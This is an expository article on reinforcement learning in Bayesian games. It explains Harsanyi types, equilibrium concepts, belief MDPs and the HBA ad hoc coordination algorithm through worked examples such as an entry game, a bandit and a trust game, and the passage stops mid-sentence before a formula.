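# Reinforcement learning in Bayesian games: putting beliefs about other players' types into the agent's state

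## Private types, equilibrium and belief states

A Bayesian game is a model of strategic interaction in which players must act without knowing each other's private information. For example, a bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. A player's private information is called their type. It fixes the player's payoffs and, in some models, their whole way of playing.

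In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Most methods assume a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilistic laws. Other players fit this assumption badly because they have their own aims and the agent cannot see their types. A common remedy is for the agent to keep a probability distribution over the others' types, called its belief, update it by Bayes' rule as they act, and treat it as part of the environment's state. The result has the form of an ordinary one-agent problem, so ordinary algorithms apply. Whether a solution also solves the game depends on how the other players' behaviour is determined and whether it changes when the agent changes its own.

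The remedy combines two constructions from the 1960s, one from game theory and one from control theory.

### Letting chance draw the types

Before 1967, game theorists had dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knows. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed the slow progress beyond such games on an infinite regress, in which a firm unsure of its rival's costs needs a belief about those costs, then a belief about the rival's belief about its own costs, and so on. He avoided the regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs or finances. In Harsanyi's version, a lottery first settles both firms' costs and finances, and how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm sees only its own part of the outcome, but both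 know the odds. Both firms now know the rules and are unsure only of an earlier move, as a card player is unsure of the deal, and game theorists already had tools for analyzing such games.

In present-day notation a Bayesian game consists of

- a finite set of players $N$;
- for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of types $\Theta_i$;
- a common prior $p$, which is a probability distribution over profiles of types $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ that all players know;
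- for each player $i$, a payoff $u_i(a, \theta)$, which may depend on everyone's actions and everyone's types.

Chance draws $\theta$ from $p$, and each player sees its own $\theta_i$. A strategy is therefore a rule $\pi_i$ that gives the player a probability distribution over its actions for each type it might have.

The common prior restricts what players can believe about each other. For the lottery to represent the original situation, each player $i$'s beliefs about the others must equal the conditional distribution $p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)$, where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the types of everyone except $i$. Some sets of beliefs violate this condition. If one observer gives a firm a 60% chance of being strong and another gives it 30%, and neither has private information that explains the difference, no single lottery can have produced both beliefs. Harsanyi limited most of the theory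 to beliefs that satisfy the condition. He also reported Reinhard Selten's suggestion for doing without the common prior, in which every possible type is a separate player and each chooses a strategy before a lottery decides which of them take part.

Selten's picture is a good way into the main solution concept. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which every type of every player plays a best response, that is, maximises its expected payoff with the strategies of the others held fixed. For each player $i$ and each type $\theta_i$ that has positive probability,

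$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, U_i(\pi; \theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, U_i(a_i', \pi_{-i}; \theta) \quad \text{for every action } a_i' \in A_i.$$

Here $U_i(\pi; \theta)$ is player $i$'s average payoff when the types are $\theta$ and everyone follows the profile $\pi$, and $U_i(a_i', \pi_{-i}; \theta)$ is its average payoff when it switches to the action $a_i'$ and the others keep following $\pi$.

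Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a small case in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate. The entrant is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and only the entrant knows which. The payoffs are listed below, with the entrant's first.

| Entrant | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
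|---|---|---|
| Strong, enters | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Weak, enters | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Either type, stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A strong entrant gains by entering whatever the incumbent does, but a weak one gains only if the incumbent accommodates. If both types enter, the incumbent gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average from fighting and 1 from accommodating. It therefore accommodates, so the weak type also gains by entering. In this equilibrium a strong entrant gets 3, a weak one 2 and the incumbent 1. There is no other equilibrium, because strong entrants always enter and so make up at least 60% of those the incumbent meets, which makes accommodating better than fighting.

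The equilibrium depends on $\mu$, the prior probability that the entrant is strong. When both types enter, fighting earns the incumbent $2 - 3\mu$, which exceeds the 1 it gets from accommodating once $\mu$ falls below 1/3. Below that point no equilibrium in pure (unrandomised) strategies exists. If the incumbent fights, only strong entrants enter, and it would do better to accommodate them. If it accommodates, weak entrants enter too, and it would do better to fight. The players therefore have to randomise. The incumbent fights half the time, which leaves a weak entrant indifferent, and the weak type enters with probability $2\mu/(1-\mu)$, which leaves the incumbent indifferent. With $\mu = 0.2$, a weak entrant enters half the time, the strong type's expected payoff drops from 3 to 2, and the weak type's drops from 2 to 0, even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed. Weak entrants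 profit only when strong ones are common enough that the incumbent always accommodates. Garrido-Merchán applies this to machine learning, arguing that an agent trained against a population of partners adapts to the mixture, so a different mixture produces a different policy even if every partner behaves as before.

### Beliefs after a move that nobody was supposed to make

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player's plan of action only has to be optimal as a whole. This condition is too weak when players move in turn, because a plan can include a bad reply to a move without lowering the player's expected payoff if nobody ever makes that move.

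Perfect Bayesian equilibrium closes the gap by making beliefs part of the solution. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a formal version in which a candidate solution is an "assessment", consisting of a strategy for every player and a probability distribution over each information set (a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart). The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that at every information set, including those that play never reaches, no change of strategy would raise the player's expected payoff given its belief there. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule at every information set that play reaches with positive probability.

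Bayes' rule divides by the probability of what the player has observed, so it cannot determine a belief after an action that has probability zero in equilibrium. A belief held after such an action is called an off-path belief. Off-path beliefs matter because they affect how a player would respond to the action, and the expected response can be what deters other players from taking it.

The entry game shows how, with a few changes. A strong entrant now loses 1 when the incumbent fights, instead of gaining 1, the incumbent moves after seeing the entry, and the prior is 0.6 again. The old equilibrium remains, but there is also a second one, in which both types stay out because the incumbent would fight. Fighting would be rational if the incumbent believed that any entrant had less than a 1/3 chance of being strong. That belief conflicts with the prior, but no observation contradicts it because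 nobody enters. The incumbent gets 4 in this equilibrium, compared with 1 in the old one.

Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects to equilibria of this kind. He argues that off-path beliefs can be largely arbitrary, and that they cannot count as a self-enforcing convention when players never use them. He proposes accepting a strategy profile only if it remains rational under every off-path belief consistent with it. The equilibrium without entry fails this test because an incumbent convinced that the entrant was strong would not fight. However, some games have no equilibrium that passes the test.

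Most authors use milder restrictions. The standard ones come from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (1991), which covers games in which types are independent and everyone sees every action. Watson (2025) summarises their conditions in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*: an updated belief about a player's type may depend only on the public history and that player's latest action, it must follow Bayes' rule where the rule applies, and beliefs about different players must stay independent. Watson finds that applied papers on games outside that class often rely on "Bayes' rule where applicable" without defining it.

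In Watson's example, a sender chooses a test of a fact that neither player knows, and a receiver observes the test and its result before acting. If off-path beliefs are unrestricted, the receiver may respond to an unexpected choice of test by becoming certain that the fact is unfavourable, whatever the result. This can force the sender to choose the most informative test to avoid that response. Watson's consistency condition rules out such beliefs, because the sender does not know the fact and so the choice of test cannot reveal anything about it.

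Konicki and colleagues consider the weaker definitions of equilibrium unsuitable for general-purpose algorithms that compute equilibria, because these definitions specify too little about what happens off the equilibrium path. Their algorithm uses Giacomo Bonanno's definition, which requires beliefs to be consistent with a plausibility ranking of all positions in the game.

### Acting on a belief when the state is hidden

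The construction from control theory has no other players in it. Its starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is the Markov property. An optimal policy can therefore look at the present state alone, and the value of a state under such a policy satisfies the Bellman equation

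$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. After it takes action $a$ and reaches state $s'$, it receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. The latest observation is usually not enough to identify the state, because different states can produce the same observation. The history of actions and observations contains everything the agent knows, but it grows without limit.

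The belief $b$, a probability distribution over states, takes the place of the history. Suppose the agent holds $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. It first carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, then weights each possible new state by how well it explains the observation, and finally rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

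Kaelbling et al. (1998) illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A step east or west goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a wall at each end stops the agent. The agent initially assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it steps east and does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second step east, again without seeing the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Most of the probability moves to cell 4 because an agent in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal on the second step.

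An agent needs only its current belief, not its full history, to act optimally. Updating the belief requires only the old belief, the action and the observation. The chance of each observation and the expected reward of each action also depend on the history only through the belief, so two agents with the same belief but different histories face the same odds under any plan. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property, and one can define a fully observed process, the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs and whose reward is the average $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with the update rule, is optimal for the POMDP. Garrido-Merchán traces this result to work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965. The belief MDP has infinitely many states, because even with two hidden states the probability of either one can take any value between 0 and 1.

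Kaelbling et al. acknowledge that the reward in a belief MDP looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and so matches the true probabilities. The equivalence therefore depends on the model being correct, which is much harder to achieve when the hidden part of the world is another player's mind.

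### When the unknown never changes

One special case brings control theory very close to Harsanyi. Suppose the agent sees the state perfectly well but does not know the laws of the environment. It knows only that some parameter $\theta$, drawn once from a known prior and then fixed, determines the transition probabilities $T_\theta$. Put $\theta$ into the hidden state and the problem is a POMDP. Its belief MDP, whose state is the pair of the visible state $s$ and the belief $b$ over $\theta$, goes by the name of Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the usual reference for it is Michael Duff's work of 2002. The Bellman equation becomes

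$$V(s,b) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big( \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, T_\theta(s' \mid s,a) \Big) V(s', b') \Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the move from $s$ to $s'$.

Since $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action includes the value of what the agent will learn from it. A bandit problem in Garrido-Merchán illustrates this. A bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with different odds. Here the agent has two arms and three pulls. The first arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The second pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses on the unknown arm, its expected chance of paying is $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$.

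Work backwards from the end, without discounting.

- With one pull left the agent takes the arm with the better odds. If it has learned nothing yet, both stand at 0.5.
- With two pulls left and nothing learned, starting with the known arm is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Starting with the unknown arm is worth more. Half the time it pays 1, the odds on it rise to 2/3, and the agent stays with it. Half the time it pays nothing and the agent goes back to the known arm at 0.5. The total is 0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0833.
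- With three pulls left, the known arm is worth 0.5 + 1.0833 = 1.5833. The unknown arm is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1.3333) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6667, where 1.3333 and 1 are the values of the last two pulls after a win and after a loss.

The best first pull is therefore the unknown arm. An agent that always pulls the known arm collects 1.5 on average, 1/6 less than an agent that plays optimally, and this difference is the value of the information. Both arms have the same expected immediate reward at the first pull, so the unknown arm is better only because of its effect on later choices. Designers of learning algorithms often add a bonus to the reward to make an agent explore, but no bonus is needed here.

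This kind of exact calculation is infeasible for larger problems. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Bayes-adaptive equation as intractable and points to approximations. One of them, from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), searches over sampled futures and converges to the optimal policy as the number of samples grows. More recent methods, such as *VariBASed* (2026), use a neural network to turn the history into the parameters of a belief.

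### One player's game as a belief MDP

Harsanyi's lottery and the Bayes-adaptive MDP both begin with a chance move that draws the unknown from a known distribution, and this same construction turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about a variable. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two coincide exactly when there is only one player. With several players, one player can use the construction against the others, provided that the others' strategies are fixed.

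A player faces an ordinary MDP if it knows its opponents' strategies completely and each opponent chooses its action by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, as Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*. The opponents' random choices become part of the transition probabilities, and the player has a deterministic best response that depends only on the current state.

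Now let the opponents' types be unknown. The player knows how each type would act, $\pi_j(a_j \mid s, \theta_j)$, but does not know which type it has met. The hidden state is then the physical state together with the types, of which the player sees only the physical part. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, set out the resulting belief MDP. When opponent $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$, the belief about its type changes to

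$$b'(\theta_j) = \frac{\pi_j(a_j \mid s, \theta_j)\, b(\theta_j)}{\sum_{\theta_j'} \pi_j(a_j \mid s, \theta_j')\, b(\theta_j')},$$

and the value of the player's position satisfies

$$V_i(s,b) = \max_{a_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i} \sim b,\; a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(\cdot \mid s,\theta_{-i})} \Big[ R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s', b') \Big].$$

Here too the new belief appears on the right-hand side of the equation, so the player may give up some immediate reward to learn whom it is playing against. Zhu and Lin contrast this with a method that needs less computation because it holds the belief fixed while planning, assuming that the opponents will always play the current average of their possible strategies. In the bandit, this method would value either arm at 1.5 and miss the extra 1/6 from learning. The full calculation is practical only for tiny problems. In their paper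 on constant-memory strategies, Zhu and Lin also show that a best response to an opponent drawn from a known mixture may need unlimited memory and is computationally hard to find, even when every strategy in the mixture is simple.

In the entry game, what the incumbent learns from entry depends on the strategy each type of entrant uses. With the prior at 0.6, both types enter, so entry tells the incumbent nothing and its belief stays at 0.6. With the prior at 0.2, the weak type enters half the time, so entry raises the belief to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. If weak entrants started entering every time and the incumbent kept using the old formula, its belief after entry would still be 1/3, when the correct belief would be 0.2.

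The reduction is exact under these assumptions:

- The player has a correct prior over the others' types, given its own.
- It knows how each type acts.
- The types stay fixed during play.
- The others' rules of behaviour do not change when the player changes its policy.
- The player knows the transition probabilities and its own payoffs, sees the physical state and the others' actions, and gets no other clue to their types.

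Some of these assumptions can be relaxed by enlarging the hidden state. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) allows the other players' policies to depend on everything they have seen and done. These policies may even be learning algorithms, as long as the algorithms themselves are fixed, because their memory can then be included in the hidden state. The assumption that the other players' rules do not depend on the player's choice of policy is harder to relax. The belief MDP can accommodate a learning algorithm that reacts to what the player does, but not a rival that works out the player's new policy and re-plans against it.

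A solution of the belief MDP is a best response to the strategies assumed for the other players. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy must solve the belief MDP that the others' strategies create. When several agents train together, each agent's policy keeps changing, which changes the correct belief update for the others. Off-path beliefs also matter here, because another player can always choose an action that its strategy excludes. In a POMDP with a correct model, observations of probability zero never occur, so the agent needs no beliefs for them.

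### Hiding a type and revealing it

Unlike in the bandit, an action in a game informs everyone who observes it, as well as the agent that takes it. Garrido-Merchán identifies this as the one feature of Bayesian games without a single-agent counterpart, since a lone agent has nobody to conceal anything from. A player may accept a lower payoff now to hide its type or to reveal it.

The entry game, with its original payoffs, shows the size of both motives. At a prior of 0.6, a weak entrant earns 2 because the incumbent cannot tell it from a strong one. If the incumbent could tell, it would fight a weak entrant, so the weak entrant would stay out and earn 0. At a prior of 0.2, a strong entrant earns 2 on average but would earn 3 if the incumbent recognised it.

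A strong entrant cannot just announce its strength, because a weak entrant would make the same announcement. A gesture that lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount doesn't help either. Accommodation is worth 2 to a weak entrant, so it would copy any gesture that lowered its payoff by less than 2. A gesture that lowered payoffs by 2 would leave the strong entrant with 1, less than it earns by not signaling. A useful signal must therefore lower the weak type's payoff more than the strong type's.

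A belief MDP can model some of this. If the incumbent judges entrants by a fixed, known rule, its opinion is another variable, hidden or visible, that the entrant can influence. But an incumbent that understands the entrant's motives will revise the rule. Suppose the incumbent assumes that every entrant is strong and accommodates them all. Every weak firm then enters. If only one entrant in five is strong, the incumbent earns 1 by accommodating but would have earned 1.4 by fighting.

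## One agent among players of fixed unknown type: Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

To set up a belief MDP, an agent needs a list of the other players' possible types and a rule of behaviour for each one. A rescue robot that joins a team of unfamiliar machines has neither, and it may have no time to learn from scratch. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, call this the ad hoc coordination problem, in which one agent has to work with others whose behaviour it does not know and with whom it has no agreement about roles, plans or communication. Their solution, first presented in 2013, is for a designer to guess the list. The agent treats the guesses as the possible types, weights them by how well they predict the actions it sees, and plans using those weights. They named the algorithm Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc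 Coordination (HBA) because it combines Harsanyi's equilibrium condition with the Bellman equation.

### Types as complete programs

HBA plays a stochastic Bayesian game, which adds Harsanyi's types to a world with changing states. The game consists of

- a set of states $S$, with an initial state and some terminal states at which play stops;
- for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$, a set of types $\Theta_i$, a payoff $u_i(s, a, \theta_i)$, and a strategy $\pi_i(H, a_i, \theta_i)$, which is the probability that type $\theta_i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $H$;
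- transition probabilities $T(s, a, s')$;
- a distribution $\Upsilon$ over profiles of types.

At every step, the types are drawn at random from $\Upsilon$, each player sees its own type, and all players act at once. They then receive their payoffs, and the game moves to its next state. All players see the states and actions.

In the entry game, a type fixed only payoffs. Here it is a complete program of behaviour that takes in the whole history of play and returns a probability for each action. The program may learn, hold beliefs about the agent, or just copy the agent's last move. Chance may redraw the types at each step, which lets a player change how it plays during a game. In the basic case, $\Upsilon$ gives probability 1 to a single profile, so every player keeps one type throughout, but the agent does not know which.

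HBA has access to everything about the game except the other players' true types and $\Upsilon$. For each other player $j$, the designer instead supplies a finite set $\Theta_j^*$ of hypothesised types and a prior $P_j$ over that set. At each step the algorithm does the following.

1. For each hypothesised type, it computes the likelihood of what player $j$ has done so far, $L(H^t \mid \theta_j^*) = \prod_{\tau < t} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j^*)$.
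2. It multiplies each likelihood by the prior and rescales, which gives the posterior $\Pr(\theta_j^* \mid H^t)$.
3. It computes the expected long-term payoff $E$ of each of its own actions, weighting every type by its posterior.
4. It takes the action with the highest $E$ and breaks ties at random.

The expected payoff in step 3 comes from a pair of equations, each of which uses the other:

$$E(a_i; \hat H) = \sum_{\theta_{-i}^*,\, a_{-i}} \Pr(\theta_{-i}^* \mid \hat H)\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid \hat H, \theta_{-i}^*)\; Q(a; \hat H),$$

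$$Q(a; \hat H) = u_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, \max_{a_i'} E(a_i'; \hat H a s').$$

Here $\hat H$ is the actual history followed by an imagined continuation. It ends in state $s$, and $\hat H a s'$ extends it by one step. The profile $a$ combines the agent's action $a_i$ with the others' actions $a_{-i}$, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the probability that the others choose $a_{-i}$ if their types are $\theta_{-i}^*$. The two lines together are the earlier belief-MDP equation, written in terms of the whole history because a type's behaviour may depend on all of it.

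In a small example, an agent plays a trust game with the same partner for two rounds. In each round, the agent can decline, for a reward of 0, or trust the partner, for a reward of 1 if the partner honours the trust and −2 if the partner betrays it. The agent assigns prior probability 0.3 to a good type that always honours trust and 0.7 to a bad type that honours it half the time. The probability that the partner honours trust in the first round is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the expected reward from trusting in that round is 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.05. An agent with only one round to play should decline.

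With two rounds, trusting in the first also gives the agent information it can use in the second. If the partner honours the trust, the agent's belief that the partner is good rises to 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46, and trusting again is worth 0.192. If the partner betrays the trust, the agent knows the partner is bad and declines from then on. The whole plan is worth −0.05 + 0.65 × 0.192 = +0.075, so the agent should trust in the first round.

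This answer depends on updating the belief during planning. The 2013 version of HBA computes the posterior from the actual history and holds it fixed while it plans, so it would value each round at −0.05 and decline both. The equations above follow the later version in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), which recomputes the posterior after every imagined step. The computation grows exponentially with planning depth, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample a limited number of futures.

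### Why HBA seeks a best response

The formula for $E$ is one player's part of the Bayes-Nash condition, with the posterior in place of the common prior and long-term payoff in place of immediate payoff. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy deliberately left out the requirement that the other players also optimise. A game may have several equilibria, some of them bad for everyone, and a Nash equilibrium does not specify what to do after a player departs from it. Their main objection is that equilibrium requires assumptions that are too strong for unfamiliar players, who may not be rational or may not keep beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. The designer also controls only one player, whereas an equilibrium prescribes a strategy for every player.

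HBA can therefore start playing at once, without solving the game, but it has no built-in guarantee of doing well. Albrecht and colleagues studied when it does well, and most of their results concern the quality of its beliefs.

### Three ways to form the posterior

In step 1, the likelihood of a type is the product of the probabilities that the type assigns to the player's observed actions. The resulting product posterior is the standard choice. If the types never change, the list includes the true ones, and the prior gives every listed type a positive probability, then HBA's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate. This result extends a convergence theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved for games without states.

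An agent can predict its partner accurately without knowing the partner's type, however. Suppose a partner cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defected, the partner has a 0.1 or 0.5 probability, depending on its type, of switching to defecting forever. After the switch both types behave identically, so the agent predicts perfectly but never learns which one it has met. By then it has also lost the partner's cooperation for good. This example from *Belief and Truth* undermines Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2013 argument that HBA becomes optimally efficient against a broad class of listed types because, from some point on, it knows which types it faces.

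The product posterior does not work if types change during play. Suppose a partner switches at random between the types "always A" and "always B". Once the partner has played both actions, each type has a likelihood of zero because it assigned probability zero to one of them, so the posterior is undefined.

A sum posterior avoids this by adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so one impossible action no longer eliminates a type. It learns the right proportions for the switching partner, but it can give wrong beliefs about a partner who never changes. If the partner always plays A, and the list also contains a type that plays A or B with equal probability, every round adds 1 to the true type's score and 0.5 to the other's, so the belief stays at 2/3 and 1/3 forever. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution if, on average and in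 the long run, the types stop choosing the same actions as each other and stop randomising. The trust game violates both conditions. After ten honoured rounds in a row, the chance of a good partner would be above 0.99 under the product posterior but still 0.46 under the sum posterior.

Neither formula can represent a dependence between players' types, because both keep a separate belief about each player. If two partners switch between two types but never have the same type at once, the sum posterior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that never occur. A correlated posterior assigns probabilities to whole combinations of types and learns the correct distribution under the same conditions on overlap and randomness as the sum posterior. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of players.

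*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) presents HARP, a method for coordinating language-model agents. HARP still keeps a separate posterior for each partner, over a fixed library of personas, and updates it by an explicit formula without training a belief model. These separate beliefs are exact if the types are independent under the prior and each partner's actions depend only on its own type and on what everyone has seen.

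### Tests against programs and people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, a grid world in which players collect food. Each player and each food item has a level, and players standing next to an item can load it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. HBA's list of types held four simple hand-written rules, such as "go to the closest food" and "go to the closest food you can load alone". In the hardest test, with three players and eight food items, none of the partners' true types was on this list. The partners instead followed versions of the rules with shorter sight or used one of two learning algorithms. Each partner also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type every 10 to 30 steps.

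HBA still earned more than twice as much per step in completed games as three standard learning algorithms, and more than three times as much when it used a sum posterior that gave recent actions extra weight. It finished about 83% of the games, against 73% to 75% for the learning algorithms. Those algorithms had to gather evidence separately for each state, whereas a hypothesised type predicts behaviour even in states the agent has never visited. Six people who played the same games finished all of them and outperformed even a version of HBA that knew the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute part of this gap to people's better planning.

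They also ran an experiment with 427 visitors to a Royal Society exhibition in 2012. Each visitor chose a game and played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a learning algorithm, without knowing which was which.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, HBA's list included strategies such as tit for tat, which repeats the other player's last move. HBA could therefore predict that its cooperation would influence a tit-for-tat player. In over 28% of its matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm. But the two algorithms' average payoffs were statistically the same, so only the visitors benefited from the extra cooperation.

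In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA had a winning rate of 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the learning algorithm, though average payoffs again did not differ significantly. Planning mattered little here because HBA looked only one round ahead. Its advantage came from quickly detecting changes in visitors' patterns of play. According to HBA's posteriors, visitors went through about eight types in 20 rounds and kept each for 2.5 rounds. These figures may overstate how often people changed strategy, since someone who chose at random would also seem to switch types.

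### How the prior affects play

Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior over types had a significant effect on HBA's payoffs, even in matches that lasted 10,000 rounds and even though HBA in many cases identified the true type after 3 to 5 rounds. They compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games in which two players have two actions each. HBA's list of ten types always included the true one.

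This happens because different priors lead HBA to open differently. The other player adapts to what it sees, and play can settle into a different pattern before HBA has identified the type. An agent that plans far enough ahead can notice the mistake and steer play back. Planning deeper, but not deep enough for that, can increase the prior's effect. Over a short horizon the types may look alike, in which case every prior leads to the same opening, but a longer horizon reveals their differences, so the prior starts to influence the choice.

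A prior that gave most of the probability to types against which HBA could get high payoffs consistently raised HBA's payoffs. One that favoured types that would themselves get high payoffs consistently raised the other player's payoffs and the total. A prior that favoured a random half of the list had no consistent effect. None of these priors contained evidence about the true type, which the experimenters had selected independently. The prior worked as a choice of opening strategy. An optimistic agent begins with moves that do well if its optimism is correct, and corrects itself quickly if it is not. Harsanyi's common prior, by contrast, has to match the true odds.

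### When the true type is missing from the list

An agent can succeed even if its list of hypotheses is inaccurate. Suppose a partner alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the agent has to match its action once. If the agent's hypotheses are "always R" and "L, R, R, repeated", each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only hypothesis is instead "R, L, repeated", the agent chooses the wrong action every time and never finishes, although it always expects to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent like this.

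To find out how accurate a list of types has to be, they compared HBA with an ideal version that always knows every player's current and future types. For tasks that give a payoff only on completion, they proved four increasingly strong guarantees.

- If the ideal version has some chance of finishing, so does HBA, provided that the list is not critical and HBA takes only actions that really could lead to the goal.
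- If the ideal version is certain to finish, so is HBA, provided that the list is not critical and HBA enters only states that the ideal version might enter.
- HBA finishes with the same probability as the ideal version if the list is not critical, HBA takes only actions that the ideal version might take, and there is no discounting.
- HBA also has the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps if a "probabilistic bisimulation" links the two processes. This is a way of grouping states so that both processes move between the groups with the same probabilities.

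Existing software can check for a bisimulation, but the check requires the true types. A designer can use it to find out whether a short list of types can replace a longer one, but an agent with an unfamiliar partner cannot use it. A practical safeguard for that agent is to add a learning model to its list. If the model eventually learns the partner's behaviour, the posterior shifts towards it and the agent escapes the trap.

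The agent also needs a way to tell that its list of types is wrong. The posterior cannot show this because it only compares the types with each other, so a belief of 0.99 in one type may mean only that the others fit even worse. Albrecht and colleagues add a statistical test. At each step, the algorithm samples actions that the hypothesised type might have taken, scores the real and sampled sequences by how well they fit the hypothesis, and estimates how often a true hypothesis would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If that probability falls below 1%, the algorithm rejects the hypothesis.

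In simulations with partners that randomised and ignored the agent, the test was right nearly 100% of the time with suitable scores. With partners that reacted to the agent, it rarely rejected a true hypothesis but often failed to reject a false one, because the agent's play never triggered the behaviour that would have exposed the error. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, which lowers its payoff in a real task.

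### A partner who anticipates the agent

In the agent's model of the trust game, a bad partner honours trust half the time. Suppose instead that the bad partner chooses its actions to maximise its own payoff, and that it knows the agent's plan. It earns 1 for honouring trust, 2 for betraying it, and nothing when the agent declines. It can betray at once and earn 2, or honour trust in the first round and betray it in the second for a total of 3, so it chooses the second option. The agent then gets 2 from a good partner and 1 − 2 = −1 from a bad one, which averages 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with the +0.075 its model predicted.

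The agent's belief is wrong after the first round. Both kinds of partner now honour trust in that round, so seeing trust honoured gives no information, and the probability that the partner is good should stay at 0.3. The agent raises it to 0.46 because it has the right list of types but the wrong behaviour for one of them. After the betrayal, it correctly concludes that the partner is bad. A test over many such games could detect the error, because only 30% of partners honour trust in the second round, while the model predicts 73%.

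The designer could then correct the list, since "honour first, betray second" is a valid program. The agent's best response to the corrected list is to trust once and then decline, which earns 1 from every partner. But a bad partner who anticipates this will betray in the first round, and the agent will average 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1. Further corrections won't solve this, because HBA, like any belief MDP, cannot model a partner who re-plans against the agent's new policy.

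In equilibrium the agent never trusts and gets 0. Bad partners always betray in the second and last round, so the agent will trust in that round only if it believes the partner is good with probability at least 2/3. Seeing its trust honoured in the first round would raise this belief from 0.3 to 2/3 if bad partners honoured trust 3 times in 14 in that round. But the agent would then lose 0.65 on average by trusting in the first round and gain nothing on average by trusting in the second.

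### Exploiting a belief without relying on it

Never trusting is safe, but it gives up 0.075 if the model is right. Trusting loses 0.1 if bad partners plan ahead. If these are the only two possibilities, the agent should follow its model when the probability that the model is right exceeds 0.1/0.175, or 57%. The agent often has no sound basis for estimating this probability.

Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, study the choice without one. They measure how far a strategy $\pi$, which acts on the belief $\theta$, falls short of the best strategy for the truth $\theta^\star$ when the two are at most $\varepsilon$ apart:

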